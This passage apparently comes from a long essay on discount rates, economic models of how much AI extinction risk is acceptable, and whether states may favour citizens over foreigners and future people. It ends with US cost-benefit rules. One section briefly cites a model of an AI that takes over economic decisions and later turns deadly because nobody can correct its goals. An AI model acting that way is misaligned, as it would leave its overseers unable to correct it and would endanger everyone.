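| In 500 years | 67p | Almost nothing | 34p | 1.1% |

At 5%, the present value of the £100 soon falls almost to zero, so nearly all of the average comes from the chance that 1% is right. The effective rate therefore gets closer to the lowest possible rate as the benefit moves further into the future.

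Christian Gollier showed that averaging the future value of an investment gives the opposite result. £100 invested today would grow in a century to about £270 at 1% or £14,800 at 5%. The average is about £7,600, which corresponds to a rate of 4.3%, and over longer periods the effective rate rises towards 5%. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's result is nonetheless correct, though economists still differ about why. Its appeal is easier to see if the uncertainty is about growth. The low rate is right if growth is slow, and later generations will then be poorer than they would be with fast growth, so an extra £100 will do them more good.

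Discount rates that decline with distance into the future can lead a later government to reverse an earlier one's plan. A government in 2026 would use a low rate to choose between benefits in 2126 and 2136, but its successor in 2126 would see the same choice as a short-term one and use a higher rate. Mogensen doubts that this is irrational, because society a century from now will consist of different people, who need not share our loyalties.

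Some economists, including Arrow, treat uncertainty about ethics differently from uncertainty about growth. If Weitzman's method applies to ethics, a small doubt about pure time preference can matter a great deal. Suppose an adviser is 90% confident that ρ should be 3% and gives a 10% chance to 0.1%. An endless, steady future is worth 33 years of the present at 3% and 1,000 years at 0.1%, so her weighted average is 130 years. About three-quarters of that comes from the 0.1% rate, which she thinks is probably wrong. If she replaced the 0.1% with zero, the average would be infinite, and she would face the same objection as the donor who gives up saving a thousand lives for certain for a tiny chance of saving a quintillion.

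## What the discount rate does in models of AI growth and extinction risk

Economists have also included the discount rate in models where AI speeds up growth but may cause extinction. How much the rate matters depends on what AI would provide and whether people would eventually get it some other way.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of extinction. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−*δT*). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that survivors' consumption then stays constant forever.

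We can find the best stopping point by comparing the gain and the loss from one more year. Let *u* be the welfare a person gets in a year from consumption *c*, and *u*′ the welfare she gets from one extra unit of consumption.

1. Extra growth raises her consumption by *gc*, which adds *gcu*′ to her welfare in every later year.
2. Extra danger means that with probability *δ* she loses *u*, the whole of her welfare, in every later year.
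3. The planner should therefore continue as long as *gcu*′ is greater than *δu*.
4. She should stop when *u*/(*cu*′) = *g*/*δ*.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. If AI adds 10% to growth, the planner should start it only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%, which is 10% divided by 6.

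As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying, so the value of a year of life rises. How quickly it rises depends on *η*, the measure of diminishing returns in Ramsey's formula. The table gives Jones's results for an AI that adds 10% growth with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

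| *η* | Time in use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, she never starts, whichever of these values is right.

Welfare has a ceiling when *η* is above 1, but not when *η* is 1, because every doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of welfare. With an *η* of 2 and Jones's other figures, an average American already has six-sevenths of the welfare that infinite wealth could give her. Someone with half the average consumption has more to gain and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for the same growth, while someone with twice the average would accept only 0.8%. A planner who uses the American average is therefore more cautious than many people in poor countries would be.

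The stopping rule doesn't depend on the discount rate or the number of people. Both cancel out because all future people would lose their lives to extinction and all of them would benefit from growth. Ruth, who counts only people alive now, and Imran, who counts everyone who might ever live, would therefore stop the AI at the same point. But this result assumes that consumption never rises again once the AI stops. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would produce the 57% rise in the table within 23 years, so running the AI would risk later generations' existence for a gain they would have had anyway.

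### Whom Jones's planner counts

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth of 2%. The planner now chooses whether to adopt an AI that carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The planner adds up the discounted welfare of everyone alive in each future year, including people not yet born.

The weight of the future then falls each year by ρ − *b* + *m*, where ρ is pure time preference, *b* is the birth rate and *m* is the death rate. Births slow the fall because they add people whose welfare counts. If the birth rate is 1%, a planner who counts new people and has a ρ of 2% makes the same choices as one who ignores them and has a ρ of 1%. In the model, caring less about later years therefore has the same effect on choices as leaving out the people born in them.

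Jones sets ρ − *b* at 1%. The table shows the highest risk of extinction the planner should accept.

| *η* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

Halving the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The longer life matters more than even infinite wealth when *η* is 2 or 3, because extra years of life are not subject to the upper limit on welfare from consumption.

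Jones then lowers ρ − *b* to −0.45%, which gives the future much more weight. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk for an *η* of 2 falls from 7% to 3%, because the planner has more to lose and ordinary growth would eventually have made people rich anyway. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

The 91% comes mainly from population growth. Births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever. The weight of the future falls by 0.55% a year without the AI and by 0.05% with it. A constant, endless stream of welfare is worth about 182 years of that welfare at the higher rate and 2,000 at the lower one, so the planner will accept a large risk to get the lower rate.

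Jones shows that the acceptable risk can be high even without endless population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, a utilitarian who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50%. But this assumes that people would never find another way to live longer. Suppose humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years, and ordinary medicine would double lifespans a century from now. AI would then bring the improvement forward by only 100 years, and the acceptable risk would be 0.5%. Imran should therefore ask how much sooner a cure would arrive with AI, as well as how good it would be.

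For Ruth, who ignores births, ρ − *b* is zero if she doesn't discount. With an *η* of 2, Jones's formula gives her a limit of 3.5% for growth alone and 52% if AI also halves the death rate. She has more reason than Imran to accept a large risk for an early cure, because a cure in a century will be too late for nearly everyone she counts.

### Accepting certain extinction later

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider an AI that takes over the main economic decisions. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover and by 5% to 40% a year with one. But the AI might kill everyone immediately, or it might serve people well at first and become deadly later because nobody can correct its goals.

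If the AI is certain to lead to extinction eventually, a planner who does not discount future welfare should refuse it, even if extinction would come a million years later. A future in which humanity survives forever contains infinite welfare, while one that ends contains a finite amount, however rich its people are.

With discounting, an endless future has a finite value, and most of that value comes from the early years. At a discount rate (ρ) of 3%, everything more than 196 years away contributes 0.28% of the value of a steady, endless future. If fast growth adds more than that to the value of the first 196 years, the planner prefers it, even though everyone will die.

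The table gives the limits that Growiec and Prettner calculate for growth of 30% a year.

| ρ | Earliest acceptable extinction, *η* = 1 | Earliest acceptable extinction, *η* = 1.5 | Highest acceptable immediate risk, *η* = 1 | Highest acceptable immediate risk, *η* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 267 years | 3,567 years | 88% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 85 years | 613 years | 69% | 0.22% |
| 3% | 42 years | 196 years | 45% | 0.28% |
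| 5% | 30 years | 118 years | 34% | 0.28% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a 3% rate and an *η* of 1.5. A planner with these values would accept either certain extinction in 196 years or an immediate extinction risk of 0.28%. She regards the two losses as equally bad because 0.28% of total value lies beyond year 196.

A higher discount rate always makes an earlier extinction acceptable, but its effect on how much immediate risk is acceptable depends on *η*. Growiec and Prettner write that more patient people would accept a higher immediate risk. Their figures support this when *η* is 1, because welfare keeps rising with growth and a patient planner values those later gains more. But when *η* is 1.5, the most patient planner accepts the least risk. Ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to the ceiling on welfare, so fast growth mainly gets them there sooner, which matters less to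 a patient planner.

The result without discounting also depends on the assumption that humanity would otherwise survive forever. Growiec and Prettner point out that a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes works like a higher discount rate. The first row of the table applies to someone who has no pure time preference but puts this risk at 0.2% a year. If her *η* is 1, she would accept certain extinction after 267 years, although humanity could otherwise expect to last about 500 years.

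The very low risks in the last column result less from the discount rate than from how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption, which is in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum, and that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption when *η* is 1.5. Jones's figure is 6 years. Using 6 in their formula, with the same growth and a ρ of 3%, raises the acceptable immediate risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Changing the discount rate within the table's range makes much less difference.

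Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with an *η* of 1 and a ρ of 3%, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. She would give up so much because consumption that grows by 30% a year rises eightfold in about seven years, so the sacrifice would delay any given level of wealth by only that long. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their calculation shows that removing the risk would be extremely valuable, but a government also needs to know how much of the risk its money would remove.

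### Faster science and the distant future

Clancy discounts for a different reason in his model of science and engineered pandemics. He assumes that each year there is some chance of a change so large that past trends no longer show what faster science would do, and he counts the effects of science only until that change happens. Transformative AI is one such change he has in mind, so this method suits a decision about research funding better than a decision about launching such AI.

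He explains the trade-off with the example of a parent who could delay science by a year. Her child will be born just as small groups become able to engineer deadly viruses, and the delay would spare the child one year of that danger. But a year of science improves lives by about 0.39%, through higher incomes and better health. Discoveries take time to spread, so her grandchildren would be the first to benefit, and they will never be born if the child dies young.

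If the parent cares about her child and grandchild, science is worthwhile as long as the danger adds less than about 0.2% to the yearly risk of death. If she also cares about her great-grandchild, the limit rises to about 0.26%, because another generation benefits. Extending Clancy's example to an endless line of descendants, born 25 years apart, gives a limit of 0.38% at a ρ of 0.1%, 0.30% at 1% and 0.18% at 3%. Less discounting favours faster science because the danger comes before the benefits. The forecasts Clancy uses put the added risk of death between 0.002% and 0.04%, so he would favour faster science at any of these rates.

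The possible end of civilisation changes this. Clancy counts the benefits of science only while present trends last, but extinction would also destroy everything that came afterwards, so giving that distant future more weight becomes a reason to slow down. In one version of his model, assuming a steady, endless future, slowing down is justified at any ρ below 1% under the domain experts' forecasts, but only at a ρ extremely close to zero under the superforecasters' forecasts.

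### Impatience can delay a launch or hasten it

Bostrom finds that discounting can push a launch date in either direction. He adds pure time preference to his timing model for people alive now. If life after the launch is no better than life now, only longer, they should launch when the risk falls to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + ρ + *r*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. A higher ρ lowers this threshold and so lengthens the wait.

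The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to the example in which a launch today carries a 20% risk and the risk falls by 10% a year. He does not give these figures.

| Life after a successful launch | No discounting | ρ of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| As good as life now | Launch at 18.6% risk, after 8 months | Launch at 15.1% risk, after 2.6 years |
| Twice as good | Launch at 18.9% risk, after 6 months | Launch at 24.7% risk or below, so at once |

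In the first row, discounting reduces the potential gain from a launch. At 3%, the 1,400 years people could expect after a launch are worth only about 33 years of present life, and the 40 years they already expect are worth about 18. Risking 18 years to gain 33 calls for more caution than risking 40 to gain 1,400.

In the second row, impatient people also mind waiting for a better life. If they wait a year, they lose 5.5% of the expected value of a launch, because they have a 2.5% chance of dying first and give 3% less weight to whatever comes a year later. That loss is worth about 2.9 years of present life, while the extra year of ordinary life and the safer launch are together worth about 2.4, so they should not wait. If life after the launch were only as good as life now, they would lose about 1.4 years by waiting and gain about 1.7, so they should wait.

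With these figures, the effect changes direction when life after the launch is about 23% better than life now. This does not depend on the launch risk being close to the threshold. With a 50% risk from launching today, discounting at 3% would lengthen the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3 if life were equally good afterwards, and shorten it from 9.2 years to 6.7 if life were twice as good. But at a ρ of 3%, people should never launch immediately if the risk is above 34%, no matter how good life would be afterwards, because safety is improving fast enough to make some delay worthwhile.

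Impatience could change Imran's advice much more. He would wait 29 years in the 20% example if the yearly risk of extinction from other causes were 0.1%. If he adopted a ρ of 1%, and expected a steady population and no further danger after a successful launch, the same method would give a wait of about 30 years for a future in which life is equally good, but only 13 for one in which it is twice as good. He would also need a better reason to discount than Ruth does, because her rate can represent people's impatience about their own lives.

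### Weak points in the models

Nobody knows the extinction risk that these models use as an input. Jones calls his yearly figures "completely made up". Growiec and Prettner list published guesses that range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to above 95% (the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky). Calculating the highest acceptable risk avoids choosing among these guesses, but a government still needs to know whether the real risk is above or below that limit. If the limit is 5%, for example, it is of little use unless experts can tell a 1% risk from a 20% risk.

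The models also apply estimates of *η* from ordinary incomes to much higher ones. Very few people live on 55 times what an average American consumes, which is about $2.2 million a year, and AI might create goods that no amount of money can buy today. The formulas can also fail at low incomes. With an *η* of 2 and Jones's figures, welfare falls to zero at about $5,700 a year. This implies that life on less is worse than death, but billions of people live on less and few of them would agree that their lives are that bad.

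Jones acknowledges that he leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is safer. His planner also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as no better than a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, a judgment many people would reject.

Finally, all these models assume that a single planner makes the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares such a planner with rivals who race to build artificial general intelligence. It finds that the rivals who worry most about existential risk and about others' poor safety standards have the strongest reason to race, even though their own safety research is also inadequate. A rule under which a single planner would wait may therefore have little influence on competing developers.

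Even a planner with no rivals could not simply choose when AI reaches a given level of capability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a formula for how long that level is delayed when a smaller share of research goes to capabilities. If research resources double every year and progress is proportional to them, halving the share used for capabilities moves a milestone from five years away to just under six.

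The people who decide may also be unusually willing to take risks. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this is true of some political leaders and heads of AI companies, judging by their public statements and careers. With growth of 30% and a *ρ* of 3%, a leader whose *η* was 1 would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction on everyone's behalf, while citizens whose *η* was 1.5 would accept no more than 0.28%.

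## Whether a state may favour its own citizens

A leader who risks human extinction also risks the lives of foreigners, who had no part in choosing him and may gain little if he succeeds. Whether he may do this depends partly on what a state owes foreigners.

Someone who says a state should put its own citizens first could mean that foreigners have no moral standing, that they have standing but their interests count for less, or that everyone counts equally but officials have special duties to the people they serve, as a teacher has to her pupils.

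Denying foreigners standing is hard to defend, because they feel, reason and are human just as citizens are. Giving them less weight is odd too, because if a Kenyan's life simply mattered less than a Canadian's, even the Kenyan government ought to save Canadians first. Most people believe instead that each government should look after its own citizens, which is a claim about special duties. Goodin (1988), in *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, explains that these duties bind particular people to particular others, unlike the general duties we have to everyone.

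An official might save one citizen rather than two foreigners because he has special duties to citizens or because foreigners count for less. But special duties apply only in certain settings. In *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, Davis (2021) imagines a plane crash that strands people of many nationalities on an island. A survivor who can share out the supplies has no special reason to favour her compatriots. If her country's navy arrives with room for only some of the survivors, its crew has a reason to take its own citizens first, but a fishing crew from the same country would not. Davis attributes this difference to the navy being an institution the citizens share. If foreigners mattered less, the survivor and both crews should all favour compatriots.

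### Four arguments for partiality

The political theorist David Miller, in *And Who is My Neighbour?*, bases duties to compatriots on the value of relationships:

1. Friends, relatives and colleagues owe each other help that they do not owe to strangers.
2. These duties are part of what such relationships are. Someone who would never put herself out for a friend is not much of a friend.
3. A nation is a relationship of this kind, because its members share memories and a culture and want to go on living together.
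4. Compatriots therefore owe each other help that they do not owe to foreigners.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful. *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* discusses an objection from Nils Holtug, who points out that we have personal relations with only a tiny fraction of our compatriots. Miller accepts that nations are "imagined communities", but thinks the loyalty people feel is real enough to create duties. But loyalty alone can't create duties, since members of a criminal gang feel it too.

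In *Families, Nations, and Strangers* (1994), Samuel Scheffler sets out two objections to duties that come from belonging to a group, without taking a side. One is that nobody can acquire duties merely by belonging to a group she never chose. But most people think children have duties to their parents, whom they didn't choose either.

The other objection concerns outsiders. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl have equal claims on one another's help, until Ana and Ben join a group whose members must put each other first. Carl's claims on them are now weaker, though their claims on him are as strong as before. If Ana and Ben were already richer than Carl, their new duties add to their advantage. Scheffler expects many people to find this most troubling when the groups are nations. But someone who raises this objection against rich nations must explain why rich parents may still spend most of their money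 on their own children.

Thomas Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of global justice*, appeals to shared laws rather than shared feeling:

1. A state forces its citizens to obey its laws.
2. It does so in their name, so they share responsibility for those laws.
3. People in this position can demand a justification for large inequalities that the laws produce.
4. No world government stands in the same relation to everyone.
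5. Citizens therefore owe each other a fair distribution of wealth that they do not owe to foreigners.

This limits only the duty to reduce inequality. Nagel thinks duties to relieve extreme suffering and protect basic rights extend to everyone. Michael Blake's *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy* (2001) reaches a similar conclusion from a theory that is impartial between all people. Blake argues that coercion threatens people's freedom to run their own lives, so a state owes a special justification to those it coerces. On his view foreigners count fully, but concern about how much people have relative to one another applies only among those under the same state's laws.

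A state also coerces foreigners when its border guards turn away people who had no part in making the rules. If coercion calls for justification, a state that exposed foreigners to a deadly danger without asking them would also have a great deal to justify.

Another argument is that a government is its citizens' trustee, because they pay for it and authorise it to act for them, and a trustee must serve the people she acts for. Lange (2022) distinguishes permission to favour someone from a duty to do so. A private donor may need only permission, but an official acting as a trustee has a duty. Goodin quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote that a state may consult its own citizens' welfare when deciding how to use "its own moneys".

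However, a trustee can't gain rights that her clients lack. A lawyer must work hard for her client, but may not poison a hostile witness. Similarly, rich people can't escape a duty to help a poor neighbour by hiring a manager who looks after only their interests.

Goodin thinks special duties are merely a way of dividing up general ones. If a hundred people on a beach tried to save the same drowning swimmer, they would get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Hospitals assign each patient to a particular doctor for similar reasons. In the same way, national borders match each person with a state responsible for protecting her.

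This justifies partiality only while the system works. A refugee whom no state protects is like a patient the hospital forgot to assign to a doctor, and all states share responsibility for her. A state that lacks the resources to look after its people has a claim to help from other states. Goodin concludes that in the world as it is, giving priority to compatriots is often, perhaps usually, wrong.

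None of these arguments implies that a foreigner's life is worth less. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy (2023) describes three main ways to defend partiality, two of which derive it from general duties of justice. The third appeals to relationships, as Miller does, but everyone still has duties to outsiders under this approach.

### The accident of birth

Cosmopolitanism is the moral view that every person counts equally, whatever their nationality. Someone can accept this and still think that officials have special duties to their own citizens. But many cosmopolitans argue that states favour their own citizens far too much.

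Peter Singer's best-known example is a passer-by who can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond but would ruin his clothes. The passer-by plainly ought to save the child, and Singer argues that if the price of the clothes would save a distant famine victim, he has just as strong a duty to send the money. Miller replies that only the passer-by can save the child, whereas millions of people could help the famine victim and nobody has given any one of them the job. But if several people stood around the pond doing nothing, each of them would still have a duty to act. Miller's reply is better at explaining why people should share the cost of helping than why they may leave the victim to die.

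A more general argument starts from the fact that nobody deserves to be born in a rich country:

1. Facts that people did nothing to deserve should not determine how well their lives go.
2. A person's country of birth is such a fact, and it makes an enormous difference to her income, health and freedom.
3. The resulting inequalities are therefore unjust.

Charles Beitz developed this idea from the work of John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, notes that Rawls applied his theory of distributive justice only within a single country. Beitz objected that people choosing fair rules should not know their nationality either, since they might live in a country with few resources. Simon Caney, in *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, also thinks it unjust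 that some people have vastly better opportunities than others, and rejects Blake's view that such comparisons matter only within a state.

Defenders of partiality can answer that who one's parents are is also a matter of luck, yet parents have special duties to their children. This shows that an unchosen tie can create duties, but not that the resulting inequalities are fair. Many people think parents should care most for their own children and also pay taxes so that other children can go to school. Martha Nussbaum, who calls nationality an accident of birth, similarly allows people to give special care to those around them, mainly because this is usually the most sensible way to do good.

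### Withholding help and imposing risk

Someone can consistently hold that a state may spend its whole health budget at home but may not put foreigners in mortal danger for its citizens' benefit. Foreigners miss out on help when the money is spent at home, but endangering them makes them worse off than if the state had left them alone. Miller defends partiality, but he says that our duties to foreigners are mainly duties not to harm them, including duties not to kill, exploit or steal.

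Goodin goes further and argues that states must often be more careful about harming foreigners than about harming citizens. Under international law, a government may let factory fumes damage the health and property of its own people, but not of people across the border. At the time, American law capped a nuclear operator's liability for an accident at $560 million. If a reactor near Detroit had polluted Canada, international law would not have applied this cap to the damages owed to Canadians.

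One explanation is that citizens accept some burdens in return for the benefits of living together, whereas foreigners bear the harm without the benefits. Goodin admits that international law is only a rough guide to morality, but the pattern makes sense.

Some philosophers allow more partiality in war. Davis discusses Thomas Hurka's example of a father who can save his daughter from an attacker only by throwing a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Hurka thinks the father may throw it, though an unrelated rescuer may not. He concludes that a nation at war may give some preference to its own civilians over enemy civilians whom it kills as a side effect.

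In *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, Seth Lazar argues that soldiers' duties to protect their own people can sometimes override the rights of those they kill, but that this does not permit soldiers to kill noncombatants intentionally. According to *A Reply to McMahan*, Jeff McMahan's central objection is that Lazar never explains how a duty to associates could override the duty not to kill someone who has done nothing to lose their right to life.

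Hurka's and Lazar's cases involve defence against an attack, so even if they are right, their conclusions may not apply to other ways of protecting one's own. Few people would let the father brew a medicine for his daughter at home if the fumes might well kill the family next door.

The size of the risk matters too. Driving a sick child to hospital puts strangers in slight danger, and nobody objects. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. The drive passes this test because the strangers can drive to hospital too. On the same test, a state that puts foreigners at risk must at least give them a fair share of the benefits.

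### Three decisions about AI

Suppose a government has £100 million to spend on treatments designed by an AI system. Saving a life costs £100,000 at home and £4,000 abroad. If the government subsidises treatment only at home, it saves 1,000 citizens when it could have saved 25,000 foreigners.

The arguments for partiality are most persuasive here. Taxpayers provided the money, and a health service is the kind of shared institution Davis has in mind. Singer would still send the money abroad. Nagel's humanitarian duties would also require some help for people in extreme need, and Goodin would ask whether their own governments can provide it. But the foreigners who miss out are no worse off than if nobody had developed the treatments.

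A government might also refuse to let foreigners use the AI system itself. Sharing it may cost far less than paying for treatment, because software is easy to copy, although running it takes expensive computers. Miller revives what Cicero called duties of liberality, which require people to help others when they lose almost nothing by it, such as by letting a stranger take a light from their fire. He thinks a country that withheld scientific or technical advances out of spite, or merely to stay ahead, would fail in these duties.

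A government might have a better reason for refusing to share a model, such as the danger that someone would use it to build a biological weapon. Refusing would then protect foreigners as well as citizens. If foreign hospitals already relied on the model, suddenly cutting them off would be closer to harming them than refusing them access from the start would be.

Launching a system that might kill everyone is a different kind of decision because it exposes foreigners to a new danger. In a world of 8.3 billion people, a country of 300 million loses about 3 million citizens each year, and about 59 million foreigners die. If launching a year earlier would prevent all these deaths, and every death among people alive now counts equally, the launch breaks even at an added extinction risk of 0.75%. The table shows how this break-even risk changes when foreigners count for less or don't get the cure.

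| Weight of a foreigner's death, if a citizen's counts as 1 | Cure for citizens only | Cure for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.27% | 0.81% |
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.76% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.75% |

How much weight a state gives foreigners hardly matters if everyone gets the cure, because foreigners then share the benefits as well as the danger. But if only citizens get it, giving foreigners equal weight lowers the acceptable risk from 1% to about 0.04%.

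These figures are based on the assumption that causing a death is no worse than failing to prevent one. If foreigners count fully and causing a foreigner's death is instead ten times as bad as failing to prevent it, the acceptable risk falls from 0.75% to about 0.08%, even if everyone gets the cure. A state can therefore defend spending its money at home and still be able to justify only a very small risk to foreigners' lives. Foreigners who wanted the cure might accept a higher risk, but the state would have to ask them.

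### Compatriots and contemporaries

If a government may favour its own citizens over foreigners, perhaps it may also favour people alive now over later generations, but the arguments for national partiality don't easily support this. Mogensen similarly defends pure time preference as partiality to nearer generations.

Miller's argument may favour future compatriots over foreigners alive today. He quotes the French historian Ernest Renan, who thought a nation depends partly on its members' will to preserve a shared heritage. A German born in 2150 could then have a stronger claim on today's German government than a Brazilian alive now, because people can live at the same time without sharing a culture, a history or any common project.

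Nagel's argument is harder to apply to people in 2150, who will live under constitutions that today's voters leave them but can't take part in writing them. The trustee argument depends on whom the government serves. States bind later citizens when they sign treaties and borrow money, so it would be strange for a government to act in those citizens' name only when imposing obligations on them.

On Goodin's view, future people can have a stronger claim on a government than many foreigners do. A government can often leave foreigners to their own states, but people in 2150 have no state that can act for them now. Goodin argues that refugees are everyone's responsibility because they have no protector, and his argument seems to cover future generations too. They will have governments eventually, but those governments won't be able to undo an extinction or perhaps a permanent dictatorship.

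Foreigners also have power that future people lack. A foreign government can protest against a dangerous launch, offer something in exchange for a delay, return a favour, or retaliate.

Goodin points out that if a society existed only for its members' mutual benefit, citizens whose severe disabilities from birth mean they will always need more than they can contribute would have no claims on it. Most people reject that conclusion, so they can't consistently dismiss future people merely for having nothing to offer in return. The weakness of future people is better seen as a reason to protect them. Most foreigners have a government of their own to look after their interests even when every country favours its citizens, but if every generation favours itself, nobody does this for those who come later.

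The distinction between imposing harm and withholding help also applies to future people, though not always as clearly. Leaving radioactive waste in the ground exposes them to harm, while saving less for them withholds a benefit. Extinction is harder to classify. Someone with a person-affecting view could condemn a reckless AI launch because it would kill foreigners, yet give no weight to the billions who would never be born.

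Excluding foreigners can also affect a launch decision very differently from excluding future people. Suppose a minister counts only her own country's people, who make up 4% of humanity both now and in the future. If her country shared the deaths and benefits in proportion, waiting ten years in Ruth and Imran's original example would save 80 million of her future compatriots and lose about 17 million living ones. If she counted both groups, she would wait, as Imran would, but if she counted only the living, she would launch, as Ruth would. Leaving out foreigners changes neither answer because it divides every figure by 25.

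## Foreigners and future people in official cost-benefit analysis

Many governments compare a regulation's costs and benefits in money before they approve it. Officials have to decide whose costs and benefits to include, and they commonly count only those of their own country's people.

### Whose willingness to pay counts

In a cost-benefit analysis, officials value a benefit at the most its recipients would pay for it. They add up these sums, subtract the costs, and treat the policy as worthwhile if the result is positive. Economists say that a person has standing in the analysis if her gains and losses are included in the total. Someone without this kind of standing can still have moral standing, and a government might protect her in other ways, such as by keeping a treaty.

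To judge safety measures, officials need a price for a lower risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to cut their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Their value of a statistical life is $11.8 million, which was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021. Officials estimate such figures by asking people what they would pay, or by studying how much higher wages are in dangerous jobs.

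Poor people can't pay as much for safety, even if they want to live just as much. If willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, a death in a country with a tenth of American income is valued at $1.18 million. Ten such deaths then count the same as one American death, even though the foreigners have standing and nobody has decided that they matter less.

Equity weights correct for this by multiplying each person's gains and losses by how much good an extra dollar does her. If *η*, the measure of diminishing returns in Ramsey's formula, is 1, a dollar does ten times as much good for someone with a tenth of the income. The foreigner's death then counts as $11.8 million again. The British Treasury uses an *η* of 1.3 to compare households within the UK. At that value the weight is about 20, and the foreigner's death counts for almost twice as much as the American's. So equity weights make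 lives count equally only if *η* matches the rate at which willingness to pay rises with income.

Unweighted sums are easiest to defend when poor people pay for their own safety. If a measure cost them $3 million for each life saved, but they were willing to pay only $1.18 million, they would rather spend the money on food or schooling. This defence fails when somebody else creates the danger. If a company in a rich country launched an AI system that might kill everyone, the small sum a poor farmer could offer to prevent it would reflect her poverty rather than how much she valued her life.

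People not yet born can't pay anything, so officials estimate what they would pay and discount that amount. This works for a flood in 2100, which will harm whoever is alive then, but not for extinction, because the value of a statistical life covers only people who would otherwise go on living, and nobody pays to be born. On extinction, standard cost-benefit analysis therefore comes close to Ruth's view that only people alive now count, though officials rarely set out to defend it.

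### The American rule

Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required US agencies to analyze the costs and benefits of major regulations. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, explains how in Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies focus on effects on US citizens and residents, and report effects abroad separately. They discount future costs and benefits at both 3%, roughly the return on safe savings, and 7%, roughly the pre-tax return on private investment. If a rule has important effects on later generations, they may add a calculation at a lower rate.

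If preventing a death today is worth $11.8 million, preventing one 100 years from now has a present value of about $13,600 at a 7% annual discount rate and about $614,000 at 3%.

The Biden administration revised the Circular in November 2023 and lowered the main discount rate to 2%, according to the Sabin Center's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. At that rate the same death is worth about $1.6 million. The rate fell further for very distant effects, and the American Economic Association gives 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172. The decline follows Weitzman's argument that uncertainty about the right rate should make it fall over time.

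The revision gave foreigners more consideration but not equal standing. The National Law Review notes that it still focused mainly on US citizens and residents. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* lists other effects that agencies could treat as relevant, including effects on American strategic interests, on Americans living abroad and, in some cases, on foreigners in their own countries. Agencies could also weight benefits by income. Blomquist, an economist who reviewed the draft for the government, would have used such weights only in supplementary estimates, because a single weighted total can hide whether a policy creates wealth or only transfers it.

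The 2023 Circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from January 2025, according to the journal version of *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. On January 31, 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* required the budget office to revoke the 2023 Circular and bring back the 2003 one, which the office did in February. The office's director then replaced the guidelines on federal spending programs with the 1992 version, the source of the 7% rate (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

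The 2003 Circular appears to have stayed in force since then. In November 2026 two tax specialists, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, were still arguing that tax and transfer rules should be exempt from the White House requirements (quoted in Speck 2026, *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*).

However, individual agencies have changed their methods. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of controlling air pollution while it considered other techniques, because the old figures suggested too much certainty. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) says the Clean Air Act largely tells the agency to set standards without weighing industry's costs against such figures. Cost-benefit analysis therefore does not settle all American policy decisions.

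### The price of a tonne of carbon

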